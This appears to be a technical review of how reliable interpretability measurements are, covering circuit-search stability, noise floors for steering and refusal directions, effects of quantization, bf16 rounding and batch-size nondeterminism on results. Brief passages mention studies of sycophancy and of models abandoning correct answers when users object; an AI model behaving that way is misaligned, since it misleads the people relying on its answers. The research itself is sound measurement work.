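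One likely reason the overlap differed between the bootstrap and the new datasets is that the new datasets differed from the original. On the name task, Llama's circuits disagreed with the full model on 66% of prompts under the bootstrap and on 15% with new datasets. Méloux and colleagues take the higher figure as a sign that bootstrapping yields less faithful circuits, but the circuit from the original dataset already had an error of 65% without any resampling. On the greater-than task, the errors were similar but the overlap still differed, so there must be another cause, such as a difference in the number of prompts. The low overlap under the bootstrap is a good reason to distrust circuits from those particular datasets, but it is weaker evidence about how unstable EAP-IG is in general.

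Circuit size also affects the Jaccard index. In one comparison on Llama, a search with the standard scoring method returned seven edges, and a search with another method returned 448. The index was 0.016, or 7/448, so the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which studies post-training that concentrates a behaviour in fewer connections, therefore also reports containment, the share of the smaller circuit's edges that the larger one includes. Across three random seeds on the name task, the median Jaccard index was 0.53 and the median containment was 0.93, so the smaller circuits were mostly contained in the larger ones.

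A low index can still be far above chance. Two random sets of 20 edges from GPT-2 small have an expected index of about 0.0003. In *Circuit Condensation*, the overlap on the name task was 205 times what random circuits of the same sizes would produce. Méloux and colleagues also found that circuits drew on the same few edges when they varied all their settings at once. Their 330 circuits from GPT-2 small used only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges, and the most common edge was in 91.5% of the circuits.

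However, circuits with high overlap can still describe the model poorly. In the same study, when the intervention was random noise, increasing the noise at first made the circuits less stable. Beyond an amplitude of 0.5, they became more stable again but reproduced the model badly.

### A less noisy score

Better scoring can reduce the instability without more data. Wu and colleagues divide the path from the corrupted prompt to the clean one into $K$ steps. If $a^k$ is an activation after $k$ steps and $g^k$ the gradient at that point, EAP-IG and their own method, CEAP, calculate

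$$s_{\text{IG}} = \frac{a^K-a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k, \qquad s_{\text{CEAP}} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,(a^{k+1}-a^k).$$

EAP-IG weights the gradients from all steps equally, while CEAP weights each gradient by how far the activation moved in that step. EAP-IG can therefore overstate an effect when the activation moves unevenly. Suppose the activation moves slowly at the start and end of the path, where the output responds to it, and quickly in the middle, where the output doesn't. EAP-IG multiplies the large total movement by the average gradient, so its estimate is too high. In one such example, EAP-IG scores one edge 11% higher than another whose true effect is 1.5 times as large.

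The authors prove that CEAP ranks edges correctly when their contributions add up, and that EAP-IG may not. This doesn't show that CEAP is more stable, because an inaccurate score could be wrong in the same way on every sample. To test stability, they took about 10,000 prompts for each of the three tasks above, drew four samples of 1,000 without replacement, and compared the resulting circuits. They did this on two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models, separately for each sentence template, because different templates led to different circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as EAP-IG's. The two methods' circuits were also about equally faithful, so CEAP did not gain its stability by choosing the same irrelevant edges every time.

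Wu and colleagues describe another kind of variation, between single prompts, as largely benign, though they mean variation in the faithfulness score and not in the effects of edges. The score is the change in output that the circuit produces divided by the change that the full model produces, and unfaithfulness is the distance of this ratio from 1. On one agreement prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 edges but around 80 for a larger one. Such extreme values mostly occurred when the full model's own change was close to zero, because dividing by it made even a small gap huge. They persisted when the search was run separately for each prompt, which rules out the explanation that an average circuit suits some prompts badly.

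A researcher can avoid the problem by summing the changes over all prompts before dividing, as the paper recommends. Variation in the edge scores is a separate problem because it affects which edges enter the circuit.

### More data, or more than one good circuit?

If sampling error causes the disagreement between circuits, more data should reduce it. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) tests this directly on vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images. For each image class, the researchers searched for 20 circuits, using 8 examples for each circuit, then repeated this with 16, 32, 64 and 128 examples. The average overlap between circuits rose with every increase.

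Circuits may also differ between resamples because the model has several that work equally well. Suppose two routes carry the same information and either is enough. ACDC, a widely used search algorithm, removes edges one at a time when doing so has little effect. If it removes one route first, the other becomes indispensable and stays in the circuit. A slight difference in the data can change which route it removes, even though the model's computation is the same.

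Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models copied meaningless sequences whose tokens came from one of four bands of frequency in the training data or, in a fifth condition, from a mix of the bands. The researchers ran three circuit searches per condition in each model, which produced 75 circuits.

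The circuits for different token-frequency bands had different edges, but this may not mean that the models process rare and common tokens differently. Edges specific to one band also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuit's performance. The computation still worked after internal activations were swapped between bands. Repeated searches within one band produced different circuits that performed the same computation.

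The study tested its procedure on small transformers trained on a task with two rules, to check that it could detect a real difference. In six of these networks, ablation confirmed that the rules depended on different components, and the procedure found both the structural and the functional difference. On the copying task, it could still have missed a very small specialisation, because its power reached 80% only for an accuracy advantage of at least 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model.

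These tests depended on keeping only the edges the search had selected. Many studies instead keep all outgoing edges of any component in the circuit. Keeping the extra edges raised the apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points and hid the differences between circuits.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a preprint covering one task in GPT-2 small, suggests that different circuits may not always do the same thing. At a fixed size, the circuits were more stable than random ones (0.27 versus 0.42, where lower means more stable). However, their functions agreed barely more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The study varied the ablation method, the output measure and other settings as well as the prompts, so some of the circuits may be answers to different questions.

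Researchers cannot learn whether several circuits work equally well just by collecting more data. With unlimited data from one distribution, a deterministic algorithm would return the same circuit every time, giving a Jaccard index of 1, but another circuit might perform just as well. This problem is called non-identifiability. To find out whether two circuits are interchangeable, researchers have to test each one on held-out data from the other's sample, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did across their bands. If both perform equally well, their different edges are not evidence of different mechanisms.

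### From edges to directions

When researchers use a circuit only to construct a direction, its exact edges may matter less. *CircuitSteer* (2026) describes a method that finds a circuit of features in the language model Gemma-2-2B and averages the directions of those features to steer the model. The researchers ran the method on two independent samples of contrasting examples and compared the resulting directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

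| Behaviour | Jaccard index of edges | Cosine of directions |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Sycophancy | 0.58 | 0.97 |

The behaviour with less stable edges had the more stable direction, because the direction is an average over many features and exchanging a few hardly changes it. The unwanted behaviour also fell by a similar amount on both samples. However, with only two samples, each row is based on a single comparison.

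Whether a cosine of 0.90 is high depends on how closely two estimates would agree if they differed only through sampling error. Varshney (2026) calls this level of agreement the noise floor and, in the single-author preprint *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, calculates it for the most common kind of direction, the difference in means. For example, a researcher obtains a refusal direction by averaging the activations over harmful prompts and subtracting the average over harmless ones.

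Suppose each class has $n$ examples and the layer has $d$ activations. Within a class, each activation has standard deviation $\sigma$. The true class means are a distance $\delta$ apart, and the ratio $\rho = \delta/\sigma$ measures how well separated the classes are. If we split the examples of each class into two halves and estimate the direction from each half, each class mean is computed from $n/2$ examples and has variance $2\sigma^2/n$ in every coordinate. The difference between the two class means in each half then has variance $4\sigma^2/n$ in every coordinate.

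The errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average in the dot product of the two estimates, which has an expected value of $\delta^2$. They don't cancel in the length of an estimate. Its expected squared length is $\delta^2$ plus the error variance from all $d$ coordinates, or $\delta^2 + 4d\sigma^2/n$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\cos] \approx \frac{\delta^2}{\delta^2 + 4d\sigma^2/n} = \frac{1}{1+4/\kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{n\rho^2}{d}.$$

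In simulations of eleven settings, the formula was off by at most 0.0015.

For a layer with 4,096 activations and classes with $\rho = 5$, an expected cosine of 0.9 requires $\kappa = 36$, which means about 5,900 examples per class. With 100 examples per class, the expected cosine is 0.13. If a researcher compares directions from two separate samples of $n$ examples per class, instead of two halves of one sample, each estimate has half the error variance, and $2/\kappa$ replaces $4/\kappa$ in the formula. An expected cosine of 0.9 then requires about 2,950 examples per class in each sample.

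Refusal directions are much easier to estimate than this. Varshney measured $\rho$ at six depths in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which has 1,536 activations per layer, and found values between 33 and 61. With 256 prompts per class, the expected agreement between halves was 0.978 to 0.994. By the same formula, 15 to 51 prompts per class would give a cosine of 0.9. His harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets, so they probably also differ in topic and style, which would add to the separation. Concepts that change the activations less could need thousands of examples.

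Sampling error makes the measured distance between the class means too large, just as it lengthens the estimated direction, so a researcher who estimates $\rho$ has to correct for it. In one of Varshney's simulations with 256 examples per class, the uncorrected estimate was 5.00 when the true value was 3.0, and 4.03 when the true value was 0.5. Someone who planned a study using the 5.00 would collect only about a third of the examples needed. Subtracting the expected contribution of the errors from the squared distance brought the estimates down to 2.99 and 0.44.

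### Does quantization rotate the refusal direction?

Developers often quantize a model, storing its weights with fewer bits, before they deploy it. Chhabra and Khalili reported a cosine of 0.996 between the refusal directions of Llama-2-7B before and after quantization, but they did not state how many examples they used to calculate them. Varshney extended his measurements to a model of that width under two assumptions about $\rho$. With 512 examples per class, the directions computed from two halves of one sample would have a cosine of 0.992 under one assumption and 0.997 under the other.

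The comparison is not quite fair if Chhabra and Khalili used the same prompts for both versions of the model. The two estimates would then share most of their sampling error, so a cosine close to 1 would show that quantization hardly changed the estimate, but not that either direction was accurate.

Varshney ran his own test on the Qwen model with 89 prompts per class. He simulated storing the weights as 8-bit and 4-bit integers (INT8 and INT4) and compared the direction in each version with the one from the 16-bit model. As a null control, he split the prompts in half at random 200 times and measured how well the halves agreed within each quantized model.

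| Version | Cosine with the 16-bit direction | Agreement between halves in the same model |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 | 0.9999 | 0.9827 |
| INT4 | 0.9647 | 0.9803 |

Each version needs its own control because quantization error varies from prompt to prompt and can make the estimate noisier, which would lower the cosine even if the true direction had not changed. At INT4, the agreement between halves was almost the same as the 0.9825 in the 16-bit model, so extra noise explains little of the drop.

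Varshney counted a direction as rotated if its cosine was more than two standard deviations below its own control. At INT4 the measured cosine was 0.9647, below the threshold of 0.9699. The test is conservative because the two directions came from the same prompts, so their shared errors should have kept the cosine above the agreement between halves. At INT8 he reports only that he detected no movement, because his rule cannot detect a rotation unless the cosine falls at least about 0.01 below the control.

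A cosine of 0.9647 corresponds to an angle of about 15 degrees, and we can't tell from the angle alone whether the rotated direction still controls refusal. Varshney has generated 45,000 answers to test this, but is withholding the refusal rates until he has checked his automatic refusal classifier against human judgement.

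## Can rounding error be mistaken for a causal effect?

Rounding error can be mistaken for a causal effect, and how easily this happens depends on what the researcher calculates. Rounding has little effect on the average change in a logit difference if the logits are moderate in size. But it can account for most of a result calculated by subtracting nearly equal activations, or by measuring how far an activation moved regardless of direction.

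### How a computer rounds

A computer stores a number as a sign, a fraction and an exponent (a power of two), much like scientific notation. The exponent bits determine how large or small the number can be, while the fraction bits determine how many significant digits it keeps. With $p$ fraction bits, neighbouring numbers between $2^e$ and $2^{e+1}$ are $2^{e-p}$ apart, so the gap doubles at every power of two.

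| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Step between 16 and 32 | Step between 1,024 and 2,048 | Largest relative rounding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | 0.0000019 | 0.00012 | 0.000006% |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 0.016 | 1 | 0.05% |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | 0.125 | 8 | 0.4% |

bf16 covers the same range as fp32, while fp16 can't hold anything above 65,504. The price is that bf16 has steps eight times as coarse as fp16.

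Suppose a model's logits for "Mary" and "John" are 20.31 and 20.28. Between 16 and 32, bf16 can only represent multiples of 0.125, so both become 20.25 and the difference of 0.03 disappears. If the logits are instead 20.32 and 20.30, the first becomes 20.375 and the second 20.25, so a difference of 0.02 becomes 0.125, about six times its true size.

Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, measured rounding error in a real model by running the same weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in several formats on 500 questions. On each question, the most affected logit moved from its fp32 value by an average of 0.26 in bf16 and 0.03 in fp16, which matches the eightfold difference in step size. The model has about 152,000 logits, so the most affected one is an extreme case. The Euclidean length of the whole shift averaged 17.7 in bf16, so a typical logit moved by about 0.045.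 Some of this shift is harmless, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### Subtracting nearly equal numbers

In the first example, rounding changed each logit by at most 0.0625, or 0.3% of its value. The difference between two such logits can be wrong by as much as 0.125, about four times its true value of 0.03. The subtraction cancels the leading digits but leaves the rounding errors. Numerical analysts call this catastrophic cancellation. Doing the subtraction in fp32 doesn't restore the digits lost when the logits were rounded to bf16.

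Salishev, Volkovich and Granichin (2026), in *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large rounding error can get. They rewrote the multiplications in a small vision transformer as differences of squares, using $ab = \tfrac12[(a+b)^2 - a^2 - b^2]$. In the step where attention averages its inputs, the squares add up to 543 times the result. When they summed and rounded each group of squares before subtracting, the bf16 result had a relative error of 57%. Subtracting the close squares term by term reduced the error to 14%, and also rescaling the two factors to a similar size reduced it to 2.7%. All three procedures give the same answer in exact arithmetic.

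The choice of attention code can also affect rounding error. Some code stores the matrix of attention weights between two multiplications, which rounds it to the working format. "Fused" code keeps the intermediate values in fp32 and never stores the matrix. Wu and Xu found that the largest difference between the two versions' logits averaged 0.00006 in fp32 and 2.08 in bf16. Researchers who want to read or patch attention weights usually need the unfused version, so an interpretability experiment in bf16 may have much larger rounding errors than the same model has in normal use.

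### What averaging removes

A researcher who ablates a head and measures the logit difference uses four logits per sentence, two from the intact run and two from the ablated one. If each logit has an independent error of about 0.045, the measured effect has an error of about 0.09. This error is positive on some sentences and negative on others, so it adds to the variation between sentences. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 logit, rounding raises the required number of sentences by less than 1%. With unfused attention in bf16, a typical logit moved by about 0.35, which would raise that number by almost half. The ordinary standard error already includes this variation, because the researcher calculates it from measured effects that contain the rounding error.

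It is often reasonable to assume that rounding errors are independent. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that activations computed at different batch sizes differ like independent draws of rounding noise. But some errors have the same sign on every input. If a researcher adds 0.05 to an activation of 20 and stores the result in bf16, it rounds back to 20, so the intervention changes nothing. The same happens on every input with that activation, so averaging over more of them won't reveal the effect the intervention would have had.

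Averaging also fails for lengths. Let $\delta$ be the true change in a layer with $d$ activations, and suppose that rounding adds an independent error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ to each. The expected squared length of the measured change is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta+\varepsilon\|^2 = \|\delta\|^2 + d\sigma^2 .$$

Rounding errors that average to zero still inflate the measured length of a change, because their squares are positive and add up. With 4,096 activations, a true change of length 0.3 and errors of 0.01, the expected squared length rises from 0.09 to 0.50. The measured length is then about 0.71 on nearly every input, so averaging over a million inputs gives a very precise 0.71 rather than the true 0.3. When researchers estimated directions from few examples, the directions were too long for the same reason, but using more examples reduced that error.

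Other measures that can't be negative have the same problem, such as the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero if they are identical. Wu and Xu compared bf16 runs that differed only in batch size and found an average divergence of 0.00095 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). An ablation with a negligible effect would also alter the rounding in every later layer, so in bf16 it might produce a divergence of about this size. A researcher who compares that divergence with zero could mistake it for a small causal effect.

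### A four-way difference in merged models

Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, a single-author preprint, describes a finding that was mostly rounding error. Zhu studied model merging, in which developers fine-tune copies of a model on different tasks and add the resulting weight changes together. The merged model doesn't always do what the two separate changes would suggest. To find out where this interference arises, Zhu took each layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B in four versions: the original ($F^{0}$), one with the first task's changes ($F^{A}$), one with the second's ($F^{B}$), and one with both ($F^{AB}$). All four received the same input $\bar h$, and

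$$G = F^{AB}(\bar h) - F^{A}(\bar h) - F^{B}(\bar h) + F^{0}(\bar h)$$

is what the merged layer does beyond the sum of the separate changes. The four outputs are nearly equal, so almost everything cancels.

In bf16, a summary of the size of $G$ over all layers looked like a universal constant, lying between 0.0101 and 0.0116 for all twelve combinations of task pair and prompt type. When Zhu recomputed $G$ in fp32 from the same inputs, its median size fell to 23% of the bf16 value for one task pair and 14% for the other. The fp32 summaries ranged from 0.0012 to 0.0040 across the conditions, a factor of 3.4. The two task pairs had differed by at most 15% in bf16 but differed by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9 in fp32. Zhu attributes the apparent constant to rounding the weights to bf16, which adds about the same amount of noise whatever the task.

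The directions of the bf16 and fp32 versions of $G$ support this explanation. The median cosine between them was 0.24 for the first pair and 0.15 for the second. If rounding adds a vector at right angles to the true one, the cosine should equal the fp32 length divided by the bf16 length, which was 0.23 and 0.14. So the error in $G$ behaved almost exactly like noise unrelated to the signal.

According to Zhu, comparisons between conditions on the same prompts still held after the recomputation because the rounding contributes equally to both sides and cancels. An equal contribution does preserve which side is larger, but it shrinks the gap between them. Squared lengths add, so a rounding contribution of 10 turns true lengths of 3 and 4 into about 10.4 and 10.8, reducing the gap from 1 to about 0.3. The small bf16 difference between the two task pairs fits this pattern.

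The simplest of Zhu's several numerical checks was a bitwise repeat, in which four runs with identical weights had to give a four-way difference of exactly zero. All 1,296 conditions passed. Like Huang's byte-identical reruns, this check rules out randomness but not rounding error. Each of Wu and Xu's nine configurations also reproduced its own logits exactly, even though some configurations differed from one another by about 2 logits.

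To estimate the noise floor, Zhu shifted each of the four stored states by up to half a rounding step and recomputed the difference. A layer's measured difference counted as unreadable if it was smaller than this floor. Zhu first ran the check in fp32, where the shifts rounded away and gave a floor of zero, but it worked in 64-bit arithmetic. In the main condition, the measured differences were at least ten times the floor.

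Yet most of $G$ was rounding error. The floor probably missed this error because it only covers rounding in the stored states, whereas the errors in $G$ came from the weights and arithmetic inside the layer. Recomputing the layer in fp32 covered both.

Zhu also used step halving to check derivatives. A researcher can estimate a derivative by changing an input slightly and dividing the change in output by the size of the step. Halving the step hardly changes a sound estimate, but an estimate that consists of rounding error grows, because the same error is divided by a smaller number. One of Zhu's estimates, a second derivative computed entirely in bf16, failed this check everywhere and was about 50 times the true value.

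### Logits near 1,000

Rounding damages even the plain output of Pythia-70M. Salishev and colleagues measured the model's loss on Wikipedia text at 4.55 nats per token in fp32 and 6.68 in bf16. These losses are equivalent to the uncertainty of picking from about 95 and about 800 equally likely tokens, respectively.

The model's logits share a large offset: their median is 1,061, while the top two differ by a median of 0.73. In exact arithmetic the offset doesn't affect the token probabilities, because it is the same for every token. But 1,061 lies between $2^{10}$ and $2^{11}$, and bf16 has seven fraction bits, so neighboring bf16 values in that range are $2^{10-7} = 8$ apart. Two logits 0.73 apart will round to the same multiple of 8 about 91% of the time, and to multiples 8 apart the other 9%. The true odds between the two tokens are about 2 to 1, but after rounding they are either even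 or about 3,000 to 1.

With bf16 weights and fp32 arithmetic, the loss was 4.56, so rounding the weights was not the problem. The output projection, the matrix multiplication that produces the logits, caused 1.7 of the 2.1 nats, and attention caused the other 0.4. Most models don't have such large logits. In the same study, bf16 changed the accuracy of a small vision transformer by less than half a percentage point.

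Pythia models are popular in circuit research, where this rounding would add noise to ablation experiments. If the rounding errors of the four logits are independent and evenly distributed, bf16 adds an error with a standard deviation of about 4.6 logits to each measured effect. Suppose the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 logit and the researcher wants a standard error of 0.05. This takes 400 prompts in fp32 and about 8,900 in bf16. fp16 would be better but still poor, because its step in this range is 1 logit, more than the typical gap between the top two tokens.

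### A gradient that more bits don't repair

Methods such as edge attribution patching rely on gradients, which a model computes in a backward pass from the output down to the lowest layers. *More Bits Won't Fix It* (Lee, 2026), another single-author preprint, reports a gradient so sensitive that small errors in the activations change its direction completely. Lee was fine-tuning Gemma-4 models with 12 and 31 billion parameters, partly on prompts that contained CT images. The bf16 and fp32 gradients had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 in the upper third of the language model but were almost at right angles in the lower third. Long text prompts gave similar results, but on short text prompts the cosine similarity in the lowest layers was around 0.7. Qwen3.8-27B was much less affected.

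Lee traced the disagreement to the forward pass. An fp32 backward pass using activations from a bf16 forward pass reproduced the bf16 gradient with a cosine similarity of at least 0.996, so rounding in the backward pass contributed very little.

To test how sensitive the gradient is to small errors, Lee multiplied every element of each layer's output in the 12-billion-parameter model by a random factor close to 1. With relative noise of one part in a million, the cosine similarity between the noisy and original gradients was at least 0.99 in every run. The rounding errors of fp32 are smaller than that noise, so the fp32 gradient is a valid reference. With noise of one part in ten thousand, the cosine similarity fell below 0.9 in 7 of 10 runs. The bf16 activations differed from the fp32 ones by 0.3 to 1.3%, which is 30 to 130 times that noise level.

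A calculation that magnifies small relative errors like this is called ill-conditioned. On image prompts, the cause was in the feed-forward parts of layers 19 to 21, at the positions of image tokens. Using bf16 activations in those three layers alone reproduced the disagreement. Lee then blocked the gradient from passing through these parts, without changing the forward pass. The new gradient kept a cosine of at least 0.97 under noise of one part in ten thousand, and validation loss after training, averaged over four random seeds, fell from 0.336 to 0.296.

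Training in fp32 did not achieve this. For the one seed Lee tried, the final loss was 0.364 in bf16, 0.332 in fp32 and 0.298 in bf16 with the blocked path. The gradient in the fp32 run also had enormous spikes. Higher precision therefore gave an accurate gradient that was poor for training. The blocked gradient trains better on the one task Lee tested, but it isn't a better estimate of the true gradient, since the two point in quite different directions.

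Lee did not study attribution, so any consequence for circuit searches is an inference. If the bf16 gradient in the lower layers is unrelated to the fp32 gradient, edge attribution patching would give the edges there scores that are mostly noise. Computing the scores in fp32 would remove this error but might not make them useful, because a gradient describes the response to a tiny change and patching often changes an activation by far more than one part in ten thousand. EAP-IG, which averages gradients, may help. A researcher can check by patching a sample of edges exactly and comparing the effects with the approximate scores. The problem may be much milder in most circuit studies, which use short text prompts and older models.

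### Running a precision check

The basic check is to repeat the experiment in fp32 with the same weights and inputs. Converting bf16 weights to fp32 is exact, so any difference in the results comes from the arithmetic. GPT-2 small takes only about half a gigabyte in fp32, so researchers can run everything in that format. For larger models, a paired comparison on a subset of the inputs may be enough.

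The fp32 run should differ from the run it is compared with only in number format. If it also uses different attention code, either change could explain a difference in the results. Some graphics processors can also run nominal fp32 multiplications in TF32, a format with only 10 fraction bits, the same as fp16. Zhu turned TF32 off for the interventions, and researchers should do the same for any fp32 reference.

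When the whole model doesn't fit in fp32, the Pythia case suggests using fp32 first for the output projection and logits. This can't correct errors from earlier layers. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) points out that an fp32 output projection makes two runs agree only if the hidden states entering it already agree. If the result is a difference between activations, the layers that produce them need fp32 too, as in Zhu's recomputation. Unfused attention weights are another candidate for fp32, given how much they changed Wu and Xu's logits.

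The patched activations also need fp32, because rounding may otherwise erase a small intervention. Zhu planned to reject any patch that rounding had altered by more than 30% of its size, but avoided the problem by running all interventions in fp32. Rounding can also distort the final average. If a researcher adds a thousand effects of 0.1 to a running bf16 total, the total stops at 32, because the next available number is 32.25 and adding 0.1 rounds back down to 32. The reported average would be 0.032 instead of 0.1.

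When the measure is a length or a divergence, the researcher also needs a noise floor to compare the result with. One way to get it is to change the activation by a single rounding step at the point of the intervention and compute the same measure. This floor includes the rounding in all later layers, which Zhu's floor left out, but it doesn't cover errors in the weights or in earlier layers, so it can't replace the fp32 run.

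The researcher can then compare the two versions input by input and report the average difference with a confidence interval. If an effect is 0.100 in bf16 and 0.103 in fp32, and the standard error from sampling is 0.036, rounding doesn't affect the claim. This holds only for the measure and inputs tested. The same bf16 run could give an accurate average logit difference but a useless value of $G$.

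If the bf16 and fp32 effects differ on individual prompts but their averages match, the average is still usable, though claims about single prompts are not. If the averages differ, the fp32 value is normally the better one. The researcher can check it by adding noise of about one part in a million to the fp32 activations and confirming that the result stays the same. Lee also recommends increasing the noise until the result no longer holds. If that happens with noise much smaller than the bf16 errors, the calculation is ill-conditioned, and a different method may help more than extra precision.

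Some claims are about a model as people actually run it. For those claims, rounding is part of the system under study, and the fp32 value is not the right answer. This was the case for the refusal direction that rotated when Varshney stored the weights as 4-bit integers. Similarly, an fp32 run is a useful control for explaining why Pythia-70M predicts so badly in bf16, but the bad predictions occur only in bf16.

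## Do precision and batch size change what probes and generated text show?

Precision and batch size rarely change a probe's result on a fixed prompt, but they often change the text a model generates. Batch size, the number of prompts processed together, affects rounding, so the same model can produce slightly different activations for the same prompt even in the same number format.

### Why the batch size affects rounding

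Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bf16, where the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. Starting with 1 and adding 0.0016, then 0.0027, gives 1, because each result rounds back down. In fp32, both orders give the same total.

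Each matrix multiplication in a transformer adds up thousands of products, and graphics processors spread this work across many cores. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that results don't usually vary because the cores finish in an unpredictable order, as people often assume. For example, multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times gave exactly the same result every time.

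The order of addition depends on the kernel, the program that carries out an operation on the graphics processor. When the batch is large, a kernel can have each core compute all the sums for its own prompts. This would leave some cores idle in a small batch, so the kernel may instead split one sum among several cores and then add their partial results. Most matrix-multiplication kernels are not batch-invariant, which means that the order in which they add the numbers for each prompt can change with the batch size.

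A shared server batches together requests that arrive at the same time. A user who sends the same prompt twice may therefore get two different answers, even though the server would produce exactly the same outputs if all its users sent the same requests again.

### From one token to a different text

A model generates text one token at a time, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next step. Greedy decoding always picks the token with the highest logit, so it involves no randomness. But if the top two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can swap them. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two runs chose different tokens and continued from different texts.

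Thinking Machines ran one prompt 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different completions, according to a forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The outputs matched for the first 102 tokens, according to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, a blog post about the same experiment. With batch-invariant kernels, all the completions were identical, but generation was slower.

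Yuan and colleagues measured how much this affects benchmark scores by running four models with greedy decoding on 12 setups, which differed in batch size and in the type and number of GPUs. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In bf16, its accuracy on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, had a standard deviation across setups of 9.15 percentage points, or two to three problems. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviation was only 1.04 points, partly because gains and losses on individual problems cancel out more in a larger test.

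In fp32, the standard deviation was zero on AIME'24 and 0.12 points on MATH500, so higher precision removed nearly all the variation. The paper recommends fp32 for anyone who reports a single greedy run. The alternative is to sample several answers at random and report the average with error bars. For researchers with limited memory, the paper introduces LayerCast, software that stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in fp32.

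### 768 probes in three formats

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, a single-author preprint, Khatri tested whether probes are equally sensitive to precision and batch size. The experiment ran Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B in fp32, bf16 and fp16, with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16. Some probes classified film reviews as positive or negative, and others classified text messages as spam or not. Each probe read activations at one of four depths, at either the last token of the prompt or the 5th, 10th or 20th generated token. Khatri trained 768 usable probes, each in one format at batch size 4, and tested them in the other formats and at the other batch sizes.

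Khatri also compared verdicts from the same final-layer probe on the same example in two runs. The table shows how many verdicts changed. "Same text" means that the two runs generated matching tokens at all four positions.

| Position the probe reads | All examples | Same text | Different text | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% | 0.04 points |
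| Token 5 | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| Token 10 | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| Token 20 | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

At the end of the prompt, where both runs had read the same input, 0.076% of verdicts changed, or about one in 1,300. During generation, the rate was between 0.12% and 0.15% where the text matched and reached 12.9% where it had diverged. Rounding errors therefore rarely changed the probes' verdicts unless the two runs had generated different text.

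The "different text" column includes every example whose text diverged at any of the four positions, but only a third of these had diverged by token 5. If verdicts on the other two thirds changed as rarely as those on matching text, the rate at token 5 among examples that had already diverged was about 11%. The rise from 3.75% to 12.87% therefore doesn't mean that probes on later tokens are much more fragile.

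Most of these changes don't show up in accuracy. At token 20, 6,671 verdicts changed in one direction and 6,813 in the other, so they nearly cancelled. The changes don't matter for estimating how well a probe works on average, but they do matter when someone acts on its verdict about a particular response.

In bf16, changing only the batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1% of examples, and by token 20 the two runs had diverged in 25%. In fp16, the figures were 0.4% and 3.6%. In fp32, no text diverged and no verdict changed. We tested only 1,870 prompts per model and 20 tokens of text, so the true fp32 rate could still be up to about 0.16%. The small differences that Yuan and colleagues found in fp32 came from much longer outputs.

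The same bf16 change altered only 0.14% of probe verdicts at the prompt, a fifteenth of the rate at which it altered the model's next token. Khatri attributes this to the margin, because the probe chooses between two well-separated classes, while the model chooses among more than 100,000 tokens and the top two are often nearly tied. Safety probes may be less stable than these probes because they classify harder examples that lie closer to the boundary.

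### Failed runs and a change of processor

Gemma did not work in fp16 because its activations exceeded the largest number the format can hold. From the middle layer onwards, all activations and logits became "not a number". The activations in an early layer stayed finite, but at the generated tokens they were meaningless too, because those tokens came from invalid logits. Khatri excluded all of Gemma's fp16 results, which removed 96 of the 864 planned probes.

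The fp32 versions of the two 8-billion-parameter models didn't fit on the L4 graphics processor used for all the other runs, so they ran on an A100. If one of these models behaves differently in fp32 and bf16, either the format or the processor could be the cause. The same is true of the finding that batch size changes the text in bf16 but not in fp32, because the bf16 results come from the L4 and the fp32 results from the A100.

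All of Gemma's runs used the L4. Changing the batch size altered its token at position 20 in 26.5% of examples in bf16 and in none in fp32, so the processor doesn't explain the difference between the two precisions, at least for this model. Khatri's other conclusions also held when the analysis included only same-processor comparisons. However, Khatri trained each probe only once, so we don't know how many verdicts would have changed with a different random seed.

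### One label in ten

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*, found a larger difference when they compared whole answers. They studied how often language models abandon a correct answer when the user objects, and used another language model to label the responses. On one model, the bf16 labels matched the fp32 labels in 88.4% of cases, and the fp16 labels matched them in 89.6%. They had decided in advance to require 95% agreement, so they ran the whole study in fp32.

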